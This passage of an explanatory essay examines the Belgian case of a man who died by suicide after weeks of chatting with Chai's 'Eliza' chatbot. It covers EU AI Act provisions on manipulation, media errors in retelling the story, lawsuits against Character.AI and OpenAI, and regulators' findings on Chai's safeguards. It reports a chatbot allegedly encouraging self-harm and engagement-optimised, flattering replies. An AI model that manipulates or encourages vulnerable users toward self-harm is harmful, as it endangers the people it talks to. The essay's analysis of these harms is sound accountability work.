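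The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has two provisions that come close to covering what happened. Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That would have made little difference to Pierre, who had told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The ban does not cover systems that have this effect without using such techniques.

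*Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site while the Act was still a draft, welcomes new amendments on manipulation but finds their terms too vague. It doesn't mention Pierre, and crediting his case with the amendments would be guesswork. To define "purposefully manipulative", the essay borrows a three-part test: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it behaved as if it were planning how to do so, and whether the person was unaware of how the influence worked.

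Chai's system arguably meets the first part, since the company had built a reward model to pick replies that kept users writing. It may also meet the third, because a user can know that a companion is software without knowing how the app selects its replies. The second part is much harder to establish, because nothing in the published messages shows Eliza planning anything.

### The first known chatbot death

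In August 2022 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of large language models, predicted that a death linked to a chatbot would occur in 2023. WIRED published the prediction that December. When the Belgian story broke, he presented it as the first known case in a Q&A in his newsletter.

Marcus had a prediction to defend, but he mostly didn't overstate the evidence. He called causality "murky" and wrote that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible, since Pierre was already vulnerable. He thought it had contributed because Claire was convinced it had, and because of Pierre's last exchange with it, which a French-speaking journalist had translated for him. He argued that any competent professional might have recognised an imminent danger in that exchange and urged immediate care. He mistakenly wrote that Pierre had talked to the chatbot for months, although he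 also quoted Claire on the six weeks.

Marcus wanted to keep vulnerable patients away from chatbots that can't handle their situation, and to keep large language models out of therapy until there is more reason to trust them. He also saw a case for making unaccompanied minors wait. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, had told him that AI could transform mental health care, but not through a chatbot.

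A ban on chatbot therapy wouldn't have covered Pierre, an adult using an entertainment app. A rule keeping vulnerable people away from incompetent chatbots would have, but only if Chai could recognise which users were vulnerable. The psychiatrist who saw Pierre in the emergency department had found no reason to treat him, so a sign-up questionnaire probably wouldn't have kept him off the app either. Chai would have had to notice the danger in his messages.

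Marcus expected the objection that people have also killed themselves after reading books. He answered that chatbots operate at a much larger scale and that people become intimate with them. One of his readers replied that Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides after 1774, and asked what Eliza had done wrong that Goethe had not. The same reader also criticised an open letter that Marcus had asked people to sign, in which Belgian academics warned of "manipulative AI". The reader took the letter to mean that chatbots are dangerous because people can't stop themselves from responding to them, and objected that people can't help responding to *King Lear* either.

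Intimacy is only part of the difference between Eliza and *Werther*. Every reader of *Werther* gets the same words, while Eliza's messages depended on what Pierre had just written, and one asked him directly whether he still wanted to join it. A publisher also can't know that a particular reader is in danger on a particular evening, but Chai's system processed every message Pierre sent, so the company could have built something that reacted.

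Another reader brought up Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should not take over certain tasks, partly because nobody could be held accountable in the way a human therapist can. This applies only partly to Eliza, because a company chose the training text, built the app and sold the subscriptions, and Michel's question about responsibilities could be put to that company. The program itself can't pay damages or decide to change its own design, so blaming it alone would leave nobody accountable.

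### How retellings changed the claim

Many outlets retold the story from La Libre's article or Xiang's without seeing the chat logs, and some got basic facts wrong. The Brussels Times ran the headline "Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT", which is still in the AI Incident Database's list of reports. The corrected article names GPT-J as the model but keeps a passage on OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT can give harmful answers, so a hurried reader could still think the man had used ChatGPT.

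The entry in the OECD incident monitor contradicts itself about which model Eliza used and whether the chatbot directly caused the death. Its summary describes Eliza as "powered by GPT-J", but the explanation below calls it a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". The explanation also says that the death "directly resulted" from the interaction, then says in the next sentence that the system's use "indirectly led" to harm.

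Other mistakes changed who seemed responsible. *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband's Suicide*, on the Inquirer's US site, names EleutherAI as the creator of the app's bots. That shifts the blame onto the makers of the underlying model, although Rialan had told Xiang that it would be wrong to blame them. TheBlaze wrote that Pierre had named the chatbot Eliza himself, which makes him sound as if he created the persona, but then described Eliza as one of the app's default personalities.

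The accusation also became stronger. Xiang had written that Eliza encouraged Pierre to kill himself. In Futurism's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot*, Frank Landymore changed this to "repeatedly encouraged", and the picture caption reads "repeatedly urged". The published messages, bad as they are, don't show repeated urging. The unpublished logs might, but Landymore gives no sign of having read them.

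Oddly, Landymore also urges scepticism in the same article, warning that the story rests mostly on the widow's word and that grieving people often look for a scapegoat. This is a fair caution about whether Eliza caused the death, but less so about what Eliza wrote, because La Libre had read the messages itself.

Landymore also repeats Bender's warning from Xiang's article but leaves out that it was about Koko, so Bender appears to be commenting on Pierre's death.

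The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* joins two separate pieces of the story. It says that Pierre expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot encouraged him by writing that they would live together in paradise. It prints the line again as a "response to a man expressing suicidal thoughts". Belga's summary instead places the line with Eliza's declarations of love and its promise to stay with him "forever". The line is alarming in either context, but it would be much stronger evidence of encouragement if it directly answered a suicidal message.

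Sometimes writers changed the story just by dropping the attribution. In *Man commits suicide after talking with AI Chatbot, says widow*, for the Philippine site PhilSTAR Life, Uson (2023) attributed the claim to Claire in the headline. But the opening sentence presents her belief as fact, saying that Pierre found comfort in a chatbot, "but little did he know it would lead to his tragic death".

Not all the errors made Eliza look worse. AlterNet's unsupported claim of "severe depression" gives readers who believe it an obvious alternative explanation for the suicide.

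The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* is worded more carefully. Its title is "Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot", and it lists Chai's role as alleged. But its one-sentence description says Eliza encouraged Pierre to die "to improve the health of the planet", while by Claire's account Pierre proposed the sacrifice himself. The entry dates the incident to 27 March 2023, the day before La Libre's interview appeared, but Belga reported that Pierre had died a few weeks earlier. Researchers who count incidents by date should probably treat 27 March as the date of the news.

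Several of these writers used Xiang's article for material that La Libre did not have. TheBlaze and Landymore cite Motherboard's test of the app, and AlterNet and Landymore repeat Xiang's contrast between Eliza and ChatGPT. Their articles therefore combine her reporting on Chai with the widow's story, and readers can easily mistake the two for a single body of evidence.

### Cases that reached the courts

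Families in the United States have since sued chatbot companies over suicides. Their lawsuits have named parties on both sides, and each side can demand relevant documents from the other. As far as the published reporting shows, Pierre's case has had neither named parties on both sides nor a legal process for demanding documents.

Megan Garcia brought the best known of the early suits in October 2024, against Character.AI, its two founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had used Character.AI before his death. Like Pierre, he had been struggling with his mental health. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. CNN's Clare Duffy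 reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases.

The settlement ended the dispute before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death, so it is not a finding for or against Character.AI.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. It also reports the allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Chai had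 also announced a safety feature just as its case became public.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a much larger proceeding. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases at the end of January 2026, partly to handle their shared discovery (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August another judge approved the team of lawyers leading the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits from 14 October that the lawyers expect to join the proceeding.

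Through discovery, a court can order a company to produce complete, dated conversations and records of which model was running and what the staff knew about its failures. In Pierre's case, such records might show how Eliza answered his offer of a sacrifice and who wrote its persona, which reporters couldn't settle. They still wouldn't show what he would have done without the app. Lawyers in the American cases face the same difficulty and will presumably argue about earlier illness, much as Verheyden did in Belgium.

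State governments have brought cases that depend less on any single death. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight attorneys general sued it on the same day in October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. To prove that, a state has to show what OpenAI told the public and what its products were like, but it may not have to prove that a particular person would otherwise have lived.

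The states also cite models that flatter users and mimic human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate people and make them dependent. Xiang had made a similar complaint about Eliza in 2023, and had used ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot that was better in this respect.

### What regulators have asked of Chai

Regulators have sent Chai letters and questions since 2025. The first letter came from 44 US attorneys general on 25 August that year and also went to much larger companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It mainly concerned sexualised conversations with children, after revelations about Meta's internal rules, but also cited allegations that chatbots had encouraged teenagers towards suicide. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) quotes its closing warning: "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

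A second letter, from 42 attorneys general, followed in December, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). It was closer to Pierre's case than the first letter because it concerned vulnerable people in general. The Pennsylvania Attorney General names Chai among the recipients and lists some of the demands, including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The coalition wanted commitments by 16 January 2026. Neither letter is a lawsuit or a finding that Chai broke the law.

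In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices requiring Chai, Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI to explain how they protected children. Companies that failed to comply could face penalties of up to 825,000 Australian dollars a day. The replies, published in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, cover July to September 2025 and give the most detailed public account of Chai's safeguards since 2023.

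eSafety found that three of the four services, including Chai, did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a user's message. This is surprising, because Chai had introduced its crisis message for exactly that purpose two and a half years earlier. Chai also told the regulator that a separate model took over when a user seemed to intend self-harm, and that this model offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety doesn't reconcile the two statements. Perhaps it didn't count a chatbot's reply as directing someone to help, or perhaps the original message had disappeared from the app.

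Chai said it avoided sentiment analysis, which checks whether a text is positive or negative in tone, because it considered the method unsuitable for "fiction storytelling". Instead, it tried to classify what the user intended. This makes some sense, because sentiment analysis would keep flagging gloomy stories. But Pierre's offer to sacrifice himself for the planet could also pass for part of a story, and a classifier that makes allowances for fiction might miss it.

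The company's other answers suggest that its resources were still limited. It said it had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on trust and safety, and it ran no checks on users' messages for 22% of its models. It confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide in the three months, compared with 642 at the larger service Character.AI. Such reports are a poor measure of danger, because someone who regards a chatbot as his confidante is unlikely to report it.

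Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia. A subscription probably keeps many children out, but it doesn't protect adults willing to pay. New Australian codes took effect the next day, and eSafety says they require companion chatbots to provide appropriate crisis and mental health information. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.
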